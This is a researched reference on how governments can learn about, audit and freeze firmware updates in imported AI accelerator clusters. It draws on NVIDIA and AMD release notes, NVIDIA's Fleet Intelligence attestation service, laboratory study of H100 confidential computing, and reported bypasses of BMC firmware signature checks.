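# Firmware updates in imported AI accelerator clusters: what a government can see, audit and freeze

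## Firmware, signing keys and what a government wants to know

Firmware is the code that runs on a device's own small processors, below the operating system. AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models) cannot work without it, and neither can most of the equipment around them. Most countries buy their accelerators from a foreign vendor, and usually only that vendor can produce new firmware that the chips will run. A government that wants to audit these machines, or keep them in a known state, therefore depends on updates written abroad.

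In Singapore, for example, the National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) runs a cluster called ASPIRE 2A+. NSCC's *System Specifications* lists 40 NVIDIA DGX H100 servers with eight H100 accelerators in each. *ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+ Scheduled System Maintenance* (2026) is NSCC's notice to users of the work planned for 3 to 8 June. The first item for ASPIRE 2A+ was a firmware upgrade for the servers and their network cards. The notice gave the old and new version numbers for one storage appliance (3.11.6.4 and 3.11.6.6), but neither number for the accelerator servers. NSCC reported the work complete on 7 June.

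There is no sign of anything wrong with this upgrade. However, an official who relied on the notice would have learned the date but not which version was installed, what it changed, or why. The notice went to users, and it is not publicly known whether NSCC separately informed any authority. It may not have been required to. LawPlayer's *Furnishing of information relating to provider-owned critical information infrastructure* reproduces the relevant section of Singapore's Cybersecurity Act. An owner of a designated critical system who has already answered a formal request for information must report a material change within 30 days after making it. It is unclear whether ASPIRE 2A+ is designated. If it is, NSCC could have complied by reporting the change in early July, a month after the upgrade.

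### What firmware does in a cluster

A cluster is a set of servers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that they can share one computation. Each ASPIRE 2A+ node holds accelerators, two Intel processors, eight network cards and the switches through which the accelerators exchange data. Much of this hardware has its own firmware. The file list in NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* shows that even the power shelves in a newer rack have it.

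NIST, the US standards institute, describes firmware as software for the low-level control of hardware, stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. That control can be extensive in a GPU (graphics processing unit), the most common kind of accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores. Some of them power a management unit with "full access to everything in the GPU", including its memory controllers.

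A driver sits one level above the firmware. It runs on the server's main processors as part of the operating system and passes work to the accelerator. Operators can usually restore the previous version if an update causes problems. *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes* (2026) reports that a driver update over the summer left GPUs on several nodes of a Japanese university cluster in an error state. The cluster's staff announced a rollback on 7 September and finished it that evening. An AI model is further still from the hardware. It is a file of numbers that the operator loads into the accelerator's memory and can replace at will. A government that inspected every model and driver on a cluster would still know almost nothing about the firmware.

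### Signatures, start-up checks and attestation

Firmware differs in practice from the layers above it because of the signing key, a secret key that the vendor uses to compute a signature for each firmware file. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file. A valid signature proves where the code came from, but not that it is harmless or works well. "The vendor" often means several companies. Supermicro, for example, which makes servers, signs the management and start-up firmware of its own machines with its own key.

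Secure boot repeats the signature check when a device starts, so that only firmware with a valid signature will run. However, Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker with physical access to the hardware can sometimes get unsigned code past the check by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment it occurs. An intruder or a laboratory might use this technique, but it is poorly suited to routine audits.

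Rollback protection is a counter in the device that stops it from returning to older firmware, so that attackers can't reinstall a version with known holes. Once an update has moved the counter forward, nobody can go back to the earlier version the way the Japanese staff did with their driver, so a government that objects after installation may be too late to reverse the update.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board. Administrators can use it to monitor, restart and update the server over a network, even while the server is off, as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains. Whoever controls the BMC controls much of the server, and NVIDIA's *Security* page for the DGX H100 and H200 recommends keeping the BMC's port on a dedicated, firewalled network.

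Attestation is a device's signed report of which firmware it has loaded. A checker compares the report with reference values, the vendor's published measurements of approved firmware. NVIDIA now offers this check through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and operators of its data-centre chips. NVIDIA's own servers make the comparison and return a pass or a fail. A pass means that the firmware matches what NVIDIA expects, but it does not show what the firmware does. The service offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100s in Singapore.

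### Vendor, operator and two states

The vendor has the source code, the signing keys and the reference values. NVIDIA also encrypts the firmware of the DGX H100, with a separate key for each class of firmware, and decryption happens inside the machine, so someone who has the firmware package cannot simply read it. The vendor does not automatically know which version a distant customer is running. If the customer enrols in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA can know that too, and may then know more about a cluster's firmware than the government of the country where it stands.

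The operator is the company or agency that runs the cluster and installs its updates. It sees version numbers, release notes and its own logs, and it decides when to act. According to TechTarget's account of NIST's guidelines, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the system's owner authorises it. Operators can use that authority to delay an update. REANNZ's *Scheduled Maintenance* (2026) records that the New Zealand operator scheduled firmware upgrades for 30 March to close security holes, then postponed them the next day.

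The importing state, where the cluster is located, sees what the cluster's operators volunteer or are legally required to report. It can give orders to anyone on its territory, but it cannot sign firmware. Under Singapore's law, an owner who receives a formal request for information cannot use a contract, such as one with a vendor, as an excuse for withholding it. But the owner can only provide the information it has, which will rarely include the firmware's source code.

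The exporting state is the country whose law binds the vendor. It can restrict sales, and in principle it could also demand information from the vendor, stop it from supplying updates, or require it to write a particular update, though existing law may not go that far. Petrie and Aarne think it may be technically feasible to give existing accelerators firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working.

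These roles can overlap in ways that weaken the importing state further. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of them, but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity, the data stop in 2024, and about half the projects had no identifiable operator. Still, for a large share of the world's computing, the host government's nearest contact is a foreign company whose home state can also claim jurisdiction over it.

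### Pushed and fetched updates

A vendor pushes an update when it sends new code over a network to customers' devices and starts the installation itself, as phone makers often do. An operator fetches an update when its own staff obtain the package, choose a time and install it.

Data-centre accelerators mostly follow the second pattern, at least on the evidence of vendors' instructions. In NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the operator downloads the package from a support portal and installs it either through the BMC, for which it needs an address, a user name and a password, or from the server's operating system. Then it has to restart the equipment. For some components this means cutting the mains supply, if need be by pulling out every power cable and plugging it back in. Nobody at NVIDIA needs a live connection to the cluster for any of this. (Engineers do speak of "pushing"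 firmware through a BMC, but they mean an administrator sending it to the operator's own servers.)

Fleet Intelligence creates a standing connection to the vendor. NVIDIA describes it as optional, customer-installed software that reports data outward and cannot change GPU configuration. In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any means of disabling them remotely and wrote that it supports patching "with the user's knowledge and consent". This is a vendor's assurance about its own product, not an independent finding. Even if it is entirely accurate, the "user" here is the operator, who can know about a patch and consent to it without its government being informed.

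So a government often doesn't know about an update because the domestic operator doesn't know either. When the operator fetches an update, someone on its staff knows about it beforehand, and a domestic rule could require that person to report it, with no need for the vendor's help. When the vendor pushes the update, the operator may know as little as the government. The distinction matters less where a foreign company runs the cluster, because the staff who fetch the update then answer to a head office abroad.

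### Four questions

What a government can find out and control comes down to four questions, and the evidence in the rest of this reference bears on one or more of them:

1. Is the state told of an update?
2. Can it read the update?
3. Can it show that what it read is what runs?
4. Can it refuse or delay the update?

A government that can see, audit or freeze firmware updates cannot necessarily do the other two. It may be told of every update in advance but be unable to read any of them. It may read source code in a vendor's inspection room but lack proof of binary equivalence, meaning proof that the code running on the device was built from that source. Attestation provides only part of this proof, because it shows that the running firmware matches the vendor's published measurement but not that the measurement corresponds to the inspected source. A state with power over the operator can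 refuse updates by ordering a freeze, which holds a deployed system at a known firmware version, without knowing what the updates or that version contain.

### Why a state might want answers

Security is the most familiar reason. NVIDIA researchers analyzed a BMC firmware package made by American Megatrends and used in servers across the industry. They found 18 vulnerabilities, built nine working exploits, and gained control of the server's operating system from the BMC. They did this without source code, so an outsider with enough skill and a readable copy of the firmware has some hope of answering the second question. But fixing such flaws requires another firmware update, so a state that freezes a cluster to keep out bad code also leaves existing flaws unpatched.

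A government may also worry that the vendor or the vendor's government might interrupt a cluster on which the country relies. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, count 25 countries where NVIDIA has led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made computing centres. They argue that such projects rearrange dependence on US companies more than they end it, and report that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer. They also describe fears of a "kill switch" in Europe, though these concern defence agencies' use of American cloud services, not firmware. A state in this position needs more than a right to refuse updates, because it may equally fear that updates will stop.

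A state may also want to enforce its own AI rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such thresholds rest on figures that developers report themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check those figures. H100 chips already contain counters that could help, but their designers meant them for debugging, and software reads them through firmware interfaces. A regulator who relied on the counters would need a good answer to the third question, because a firmware update might change the readings.

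Checks under an international agreement would require the same thing, but the importing state would also have to convince foreign governments about the firmware in its own clusters, and they would have little reason to take either its word or the vendor's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international body to oversee the authorisation of firmware updates, so that no update weakens the limits on computing that states had agreed. Petrie and Aarne propose an additional processor that would accept an update only after enough named stakeholders had approved it. None of this is close to routine use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough.

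## What vendors' own documents say about updates

NVIDIA publishes a firmware guide and notes on each release online for its DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell accelerators. An official in an importing state can read both without asking the vendor or the operator.

### What there is to update

The server's main processors sit on the motherboard tray, which NVIDIA also calls the CPU tray, and its accelerators sit on the GPU tray. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, the notes for the July 2026 release, lists about two dozen pieces of firmware. The times below are NVIDIA's estimates for an update from the previous release.

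| Tray | Part | What it does | Outside maker named | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | BMC | Remote management | | 24:44 |
| Motherboard | SBIOS | Starts the server | | 8:00 |
| Motherboard | Two root-of-trust chips | Check the firmware of the BMC and SBIOS | | 0:34 each |
| Motherboard | Two programmable logic chips | Low-level control of the boards | | 18:15 and 13:31 |
| Motherboard | Six power supplies | Power | Delta, LiteOn | 2:00 to 2:40 each |
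| Motherboard | Two PCIe switches | Route data inside the server | Broadcom | 0:38 and 0:39 |
| Motherboard | Two retimers | Refresh signals between chips | Astera Labs | 2:01 and 2:03 |
| Motherboard | Ethernet adapters | Network connections | Intel | none listed |
| Motherboard | Drives | Storage | Samsung, Micron, Kioxia | none listed |
| Motherboard | TPM | Security chip that stores keys | | none listed |
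| GPU | VBIOS (the GPUs' start-up firmware), NVSwitch, management controller, root of trust, FPGA, retimers | Run, connect and supervise the accelerators | Astera Labs (retimers) | 10:50 for the whole tray |

Updating the motherboard tray takes about 85 minutes if its parts update one at a time, or 69 minutes if some update in parallel. The BMC and the two logic chips account for two thirds of the sequential time.

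NVIDIA names eight other companies, from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and distributes updates for their parts. It probably doesn't own the source code for a Broadcom switch or a Kioxia drive, however. A government that persuaded NVIDIA to open its own code would still be unable to read all the code in the machine.

NVIDIA's firmware lists from December 2025 onwards omit the server's main network cards, the company's own ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 products. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.3*, from June 2025, still included them. An official who followed only the later lists would miss changes to the cards that connect the server to the rest of the cluster.

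### From the support portal to the power cable

"Firmware download is not automatic", NVIDIA (2025) warns in the full guide. Once the operator's staff have fetched an archive with the packages for both trays from the support portal, the installation goes as follows:

1. Stop all work on the GPUs, because a heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable.
2. Use NVIDIA's update tool to compare the installed versions with those in the packages.
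3. Update the BMC and restart it.
4. Update the rest of the motherboard tray.
5. Install an intermediate version on the GPU tray, restart the server, install the latest version and restart again.
6. Repeat the comparison to confirm that every part has changed.
7. Run a "background copy" of the new BMC and SBIOS firmware, then disconnect and reconnect all the power supplies.
8. Update the network cards and drives separately.

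The two comparisons give the operator a list of versions before and after the update, and a government could require the operator to save and submit that list.

Refusing only part of an update is difficult. The GPU tray accepts only a package for the whole tray, so an operator cannot update the accelerators alone. If a government approved of a fix to the accelerators but distrusted a change to the switches that connect them, it would have to accept or refuse both.

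A long freeze may also complicate the next update. NVIDIA warns that updating directly from the oldest GPU firmware to newer versions might fail because the data structures are incompatible, and tells operators to install an intermediate version first. The July 2026 archive still included an intermediate package that, judging by its file name, dates from January 2025. A state that held a cluster at one version for years would depend on NVIDIA to keep supplying such packages, unless the operator had kept its own copies. Cisco, which sells servers with NVIDIA accelerators, cautions customers that vendors "can replace or withdraw firmware".

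Operators can sometimes reinstall older firmware. To force a downgrade under the B200 guide's procedure, the operator sets a flag on the BMC, installs the older package and clears the flag. But NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out some downgrades on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Customers who use the Secure AI feature with server firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could be due to rollback protection or to an incompatibility between versions.

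### Eight releases in 17 months

NVIDIA's release notes have no publication dates, but the version numbers appear to give the year and month, and the package names seem to contain build dates that mostly match. The notes run from *Version 25.02.5*, which introduced support for the machine, to at least July 2026.

| Version | Month implied | Newest build date in package names | VBIOS version | Fixes listed for the GPU tray |
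|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.02.5 | February 2025 | 12 February 2025 | 97.00.7F.00.01 | First release |
| 25.02.6 | February 2025 | 20 February 2025 | 97.00.7F.00.01 | None (same package) |
| 25.04.1 | April 2025 | 2 March 2025 | 97.00.88.00.0F | None |
| 25.06.3 | June 2025 | 29 June 2025 | 97.00.9A.00.0F | None |
| 25.09.1 | September 2025 | – | – | – |
| 25.12.1 | December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 97.00.D9.00.35 | None |
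| 26.03.1 | March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 97.00.E4.00.1E | Hangs after more than 60 days |
| 26.07.1 | July 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 97.00.FA.00.09 | "Security updates" |

NVIDIA published eight releases over 17 months, about 2.4 months apart on average. Counting the two February versions as one release raises the average to 2.8 months, and since June 2025 the gaps have been three or four months. A government that wanted to review every release before installation would have to finish each review within about three months or fall behind.

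Version 25.09.1 is easy to miss. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1* uses it as the starting point for estimated update times, which is good evidence that it existed but does not show what it contained. The 2025 guide also refers readers to a version 25.01.1, which is earlier than the first release in the series. This may be a version that few customers received, or a mistake. An official who compiled a history from NVIDIA's pages could not be sure that it was complete, and would do better to check it against operators' records of what they installed.

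### How much the release notes disclose

NVIDIA changed the GPU firmware in April 2025 without describing any fixes. All six parts listed for the GPU tray have different version numbers in NVIDIA's *Version 25.04.1* than in *Version 25.02.6*. An outsider could compare the two lists to see which parts had changed, but could not learn why.

NVIDIA gave more detail about the BMC. For the December 2025 release, it named the new version of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, and reported security fixes to the code that starts the BMC. It also fixed a fault that had kept the fans at full speed. The release also included a new GPU tray package, for which NVIDIA again listed no fixes.

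By July 2026 the highlights had a heading for GPU tray fixes, and the only entry under it was that NVIDIA had "incorporated security updates". Five of the tray's six parts had new version numbers. The highlights refer readers to a separate page for details. NVIDIA's change log for a sister machine, the DGX B300, gives an idea of how much such pages contain. Its entry for the GPU tray package with the same number, 1.5.10, is one sentence about security updates "to address potential vulnerabilities". A month later, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* uses nearly the same words.

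NVIDIA sometimes discloses more. The B300 log's entry for package 1.5.00 lists three CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, so anyone can look up what was wrong. One number dates from 2019 and the other two from 2021, years before NVIDIA removed the flaws from this firmware. Vendors have a respectable reason for saying less, since a detailed description helps attackers target customers who have not yet updated. But a government cannot tell from the words "security updates" whether the update is urgent or whether the package contains anything else.

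An entry from July 2026 records that NVIDIA updated the SBIOS to include a newer Microsoft key for secure boot, signed with NVIDIA's own top-level key. Such keys can authorise changes to the list of software that a server will start. Vendors have ordinary reasons to replace ageing keys, and NVIDIA disclosed this change. The change still shows that an update can alter which companies a machine trusts, as well as how the machine works.

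Governments already use vendors' notices as a source. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) said that the council "has observed" new NVIDIA security updates for Hopper servers, and described two vulnerabilities. One, in the controller that manages the GPU tray, had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. The notice was useful to operators in the Emirates, but it came after the updates had been released and relayed what NVIDIA had chosen to publish.

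### The 60-day fault

The most informative entry about the GPU tray, in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, is a fix for a VBIOS fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous running. According to the B300 log, the cause was a bug involving a counter in the firmware that manages NVLink, the connection between the GPUs. The counter records the total time the firmware spends processing messages. After about 60 days, the bug disrupted task scheduling, and the driver then stopped responding.

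According to Google Cloud's *Known issues*, NVIDIA had identified two firmware faults in the B200. As a workaround, Google advised customers who noticed interruptions to reset the GPUs if the machine had run for more than 65 days or had logged a particular error. It recommended a reset at least once every 60 days as a precaution. At least one of the two faults looks like the one NVIDIA fixed in March, although the error numbers differ.

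An inspector who tested a new cluster for a month would have found nothing wrong. A state that had frozen its machines at an affected version would have kept the fault and needed regular resets. The case also shows that firmware can stop a working accelerator after a certain period. Here it happened by accident, and nothing suggests otherwise, but an operator without access to the source code would have had only NVIDIA's explanation of the cause.

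### AMD's release notes

AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor, documents firmware updates for its MI300X accelerator more fully. Its firmware notes list the old and new versions of every component side by side and highlight the changes (AMD, 2026). Release 25.06.10 changed one of the bundle's eight components, a management controller. The notes list one fix, with a reference number, for false temperature faults that the controller reported when a GPU lost power or reset. A reader can match the fix to the component that changed, which is seldom possible with NVIDIA's notes for the GPU tray.

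AMD also dates its releases. The notes list 14 between July 2024 and May 2026, at an average interval of 1.7 months, but seven came in the first five months and none between August 2025 and April 2026. Readers need the dates because AMD's version numbers do not work like NVIDIA's. Release 25.06.10 came out in May 2026, so anyone who read the number as a date would be almost a year off.

Some AMD firmware is also available from server makers. Supermicro's *GPU Firmware for AS-A126GS-TNMR* offers a package for the newer MI350 and MI355 accelerators along with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If an operator gave its government the hash of the file it had installed, an official could confirm that it was the package Supermicro had published, even if neither the operator nor the official could read the code.

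AMD's notes are better, but an importing state still relies on the vendor's description of a fix. Countries that import Huawei's Ascend accelerators would have to make the same comparison with Huawei's notes, and their exporting state would be China.

### What NVIDIA can see

Fleet Intelligence, the optional monitoring service, gives NVIDIA a detailed view of the machines that customers enrol. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server, and enrols it with a token from NVIDIA's website. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check that it only reads data, but they cannot check the firmware this way.

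NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent sends and the reason for each item. The data about each machine include:

- its name, its private and public internet addresses, and the time it last started
- the model and serial number of its GPUs
- the versions of its VBIOS, driver and operating system
- the serial numbers of its disks

The agent sends these once, and again when they change, so NVIDIA would find out when an enrolled machine received new GPU firmware. The agent also sends a regular stream of measurements, such as clock speeds, memory use and memory errors. These would show when the cluster was busy, but not what model a customer was training.

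The data go to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps customers' data for 365 days by default, but customers can change this period. They can also group machines by location, for example by data centre or country. Separately, NVIDIA collects anonymous fault signals from all its customers to predict failures. US authorities might be able to demand the identifiable data from NVIDIA.

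The service runs its attestation check every day, or whenever the customer asks. NVIDIA describes the aim as a configuration that is "untampered with and up to date". The "up to date" part could matter to a government that had ordered a freeze. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a status for reference values, and one status, "CERTHOLD", seems to mean that NVIDIA has suspended their certificate. If NVIDIA suspended the certificate for an old version's reference values, a frozen cluster might begin to fail the check even though nobody had touched its firmware.

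### What a government could get from Fleet Intelligence, and from whom

Since version 1.6, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* has included firmware versions in the machine inventory that an operator can download as a spreadsheet. A government with power over the operator could start by requiring a copy every month. It could also ask for direct access. NVIDIA lets customers issue access keys limited to one of three levels, so the operator might be able to give a regulator a separate key, which would let it see changes soon after they happened.

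A state that did not want its data on NVIDIA's servers could probably have a national authority collect the version numbers and measurements instead. The agent's source code is public under a permissive licence, and NVIDIA (2026) describes a built-in interface through which other programs can read the agent's data. The daily pass-or-fail result would be harder to reproduce, because it depends on NVIDIA's reference values.

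Asking NVIDIA directly for the data is less promising. An importing state has limited power over a foreign company, though a large buyer could make access to the data a condition of purchase. NVIDIA also has no identifiable data on machines whose operators never enrolled them.

Even full access would not reveal most of the firmware. The agent's list of machine data includes the GPU's firmware and the revision of each disk, but no version for the BMC, the power supplies or the NVSwitch chips. The attestation check covers the GPUs but not the BMC.

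### Declared versions and running code

NVIDIA provides the B200 guide "for information purposes only", disclaims any warranty that it is accurate or complete, and reserves the right to change it without notice. AMD cautions that its release notes may contain technical inaccuracies. These terms are standard, but they would make it hard for a government to hold either company to a description that turned out to be wrong.

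The machines' own reports can be wrong too. NVIDIA acknowledges that a B200 may, in rare cases, report inaccurate firmware versions for the GPU tray while it is starting up, and advises operators to repeat the query afterwards. The B300 log lists similar faults. One made the BMC's firmware inventory inaccurate, another let a network device appear healthy after it had gone into recovery mode, and a third left one measurement out of that device's attestation report. NVIDIA found and fixed all of these, and they look like ordinary bugs. But firmware reports its own version number, so a regulator would be relying on the code it was trying to check.

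These documents can't reveal a function that a vendor chose to leave out. When NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors. Nothing in the documents contradicts this, but they would probably read the same if it were false. To find out what the firmware does, someone has to obtain the code and analyze it.

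## What laboratory study of closed GPU firmware has found

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have learned a good deal about the H100's firmware without reading it. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), appeared at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. It examines the chip's confidential computing mode, which aims to hide a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the server. The customer's programs run in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. Data travel encrypted between this machine and the GPU.

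The mode relies on secure boot and attestation, the same checks that an importing state would use. NVIDIA designed it to protect against an attacker who controls the server and may try to install altered firmware, on the assumption that NVIDIA itself can be trusted. It does not protect against a shutdown. The mode therefore offers little to a government that worries about the vendor or about losing the use of its cluster.

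### Watching the firmware from outside

The test server had two AMD processors and eight H100s. It did not support the protected mode across several GPUs, so the team tested only one. They ran two protected virtual machines, each with a different version of NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA publishes only outlines of the small processors inside its GPUs. Its patents contain more detail, but in abstract language that covers many possible designs. The firmware is closed, but NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system. Gu and colleagues added code to that part to record its exchanges with the GPU. To make the log readable, they took the names of 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's developer kit.

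They could not do the same with CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, because most of what they needed to see is closed. Instead, they replaced an encryption library that CUDA calls and recorded when CUDA encrypted or decrypted data. They then compared all these observations with the patents to infer what each processor does.

An importing state could repeat this work without NVIDIA's help if it had an H100, a suitable server and skilled staff. But the method captures only what passes between the server and the GPU during the test. A function that waited for a certain date or command would not show up, just as a month of testing would have missed the 60-day fault in the B200.

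### How an H100 starts

Three of the GPU's processors matter here. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware, the GPU System Processor (GSP) controls the GPU, and the Secure Processor (SEC2) supports the confidential mode. From the driver's code and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, Gu and colleagues reconstructed the start-up sequence:

1. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the FSP's firmware, and the FSP starts. On boards with a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that chip checks the firmware as well.
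2. The driver takes two firmware images for the GSP from its own files and places them in the server's memory. One is a small loader and the other is the main program.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's location, hash, public key and signature.
4. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and lets it run.
5. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's memory and verifies it too.
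6. The GSP starts the main program. In confidential mode, it then agrees on encryption keys with the driver.

According to the engineer's post, the GSP then starts SEC2 inside the chip, where the team could not observe it. The order may differ in the Blackwell generation, where the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP, so an official who understood the H100 would have to check each step again for a B200.

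### Firmware that arrives with the driver

NVIDIA usually ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, so an operator who installs a new driver can change what runs on the GPU's control processor without flashing new firmware to the device's permanent memory. The VBIOS version stays the same. In the IBM and Ohio State tests, both virtual machines used GPUs with VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01, but one had driver 550.54.15 and the other had 570.86.15, so their GSPs probably ran different firmware.

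So a government that asks operators only for the versions in NVIDIA's firmware packages will miss some changes. It also needs the driver version, which operators can easily supply. Similarly, a freeze that covers firmware packages but not drivers would still allow some changes. Freezing drivers too would make the freeze harder on operators, who have everyday reasons to update them, such as fixing errors or running newer software.

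A state that wants to undo a firmware change may find GSP firmware easier to reverse than the firmware that operators flash. Operators can usually reinstall an older driver, as the staff of the Japanese university cluster did, and this should restore the older GSP firmware unless the GPU blocks it.

Because part of the driver is public, outsiders can also see some changes that affect the firmware. Gu and colleagues noticed that earlier drivers used one key both for ordinary commands and for commands that erase GPU memory. Later versions have separate keys for the erase commands, including one that nothing uses yet. They suspect NVIDIA will use it to encrypt those commands. An official who compared successive versions of the public code could find similar clues, but would still have to guess what had changed inside the GPU.

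### Attestation step by step

In the mode that Gu and colleagues studied, a GPU attests to a checking program as follows:

1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key, burned permanently into the chip. NVIDIA issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing hashes. It combines these measurements with its built-in secret to produce a second key, which signs the reports.
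3. The checking program collects a chain of five certificates that links the signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
4. The GPU sends its report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and VBIOS. The program checks the signature.
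5. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
6. The program compares the measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch means a fail.

NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools, so a government can read them and run them itself. But it would still be comparing NVIDIA's firmware with NVIDIA's reference values, using keys and certificates from NVIDIA.

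Suppose a ministry checks one GPU four times in a year. The measurements in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Month | What the GPU is running | Measurement | Vendor's reference value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Version 1 | 4C19 | 4C19 | Pass |
| April | Version 2, which fixes a fault | 83E0 | 83E0 | Pass |
| July | Version 3, with a function the vendor has not disclosed | D75A | D75A | Pass |
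| October | Version 3, altered by an intruder | 1F62 | D75A | Fail |

The check is useful in October because it would expose code that the vendor did not approve if the intruder somehow got past secure boot. It does not help in July, because the vendor wrote the undisclosed function, signed the firmware and published a matching reference value. The ministry therefore gets the same pass as in April. A pass shows only that the vendor approved this version. To find out what the version does, the ministry would have to read the code and then establish binary equivalence.

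Attestation may be more useful for a freeze. The ministry could keep the January report and compare later reports with it. If the firmware had not changed, its measurements should be identical, whatever NVIDIA had since done with its reference values. Some measurements cover settings as well as code, so a difference would not always mean new firmware. The ministry would also have to trust NVIDIA's design to measure the firmware accurately.

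A state that wants to run the full comparison should keep its own copies of the reference values. NVIDIA includes them in the firmware files for its ConnectX network cards but plans to stop in a future release. It now also offers them through an online service and advises customers to switch to it.

### Other limits and the cost

Attestation in this mode also depends on the server's main processor, which usually comes from another company. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to protect advanced AI from the most capable states, that code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on the processor's protected environment, and that commercial designs leave physical attacks out of scope. This is a serious gap if the government wants to check on the operator, which has the machine in its own building.

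Confidential computing mode has a fairly small effect on speed. In tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it reduced the output of AI models by about 1 to 3% when the software was well configured and by 30 to 40% when it was poorly configured. Training on all eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%. They measured only speed, assumed the mode was secure, and did not time attestation.

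The researchers also report that confidential computing mode deliberately disables much of NVIDIA's own profiling, which might otherwise leak protected data. A government that required this mode everywhere would get better evidence of which firmware was running, but operators would lose some tools for observing what the GPUs do.

### What the IBM and Ohio State team found

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data pass between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Most large transfers of commands and data were encrypted, but some accompanying information was not. Someone controlling the server could see when the driver sent certain commands, and in some cases might reorder or repeat them. The team also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate a transfer's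 size from its duration. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

These weaknesses matter most to cloud customers who distrust their provider. The things the team could not determine matter more to governments:

- **Exposed registers.** Registers are small storage locations through which software controls or reads the GPU. The team tried to read about 4.2 million positions. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero. In confidential mode a firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, and the team asked it to explain the exposed ones.
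- **The source of the attestation report.** A 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's own conference, attributed attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. The team found the patents more convincing but could not settle the question.
- **SEC2's limited encryption.** SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt them, which leaves some of its signals to the driver unprotected. The team does not know why NVIDIA designed it this way.
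- **The handling of models and data.** CUDA manages the transfer of customers' data and model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. The team saw which keys CUDA requested, but could only speculate about how it used them.

The last of these is the most serious gap, because it concerns the data that customers most want to protect. Eight researchers with the hardware and the public driver code could not fully trace that route or establish which processor attests to the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA could answer most of these questions with a few pages of documentation. Until it does, outside observation can test particular claims about a GPU but cannot replace reading the firmware.

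### A signature check that needed three repairs

Outsiders can study the firmware of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) more thoroughly, because they can often unpack and read it. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, did this with Supermicro's controllers. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix for a flaw in the code that checks signatures on new BMC firmware. That September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro issued new fixes, and Binarly bypassed those too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) examined a third round, released in January 2026, and concluded that those fixes worked.

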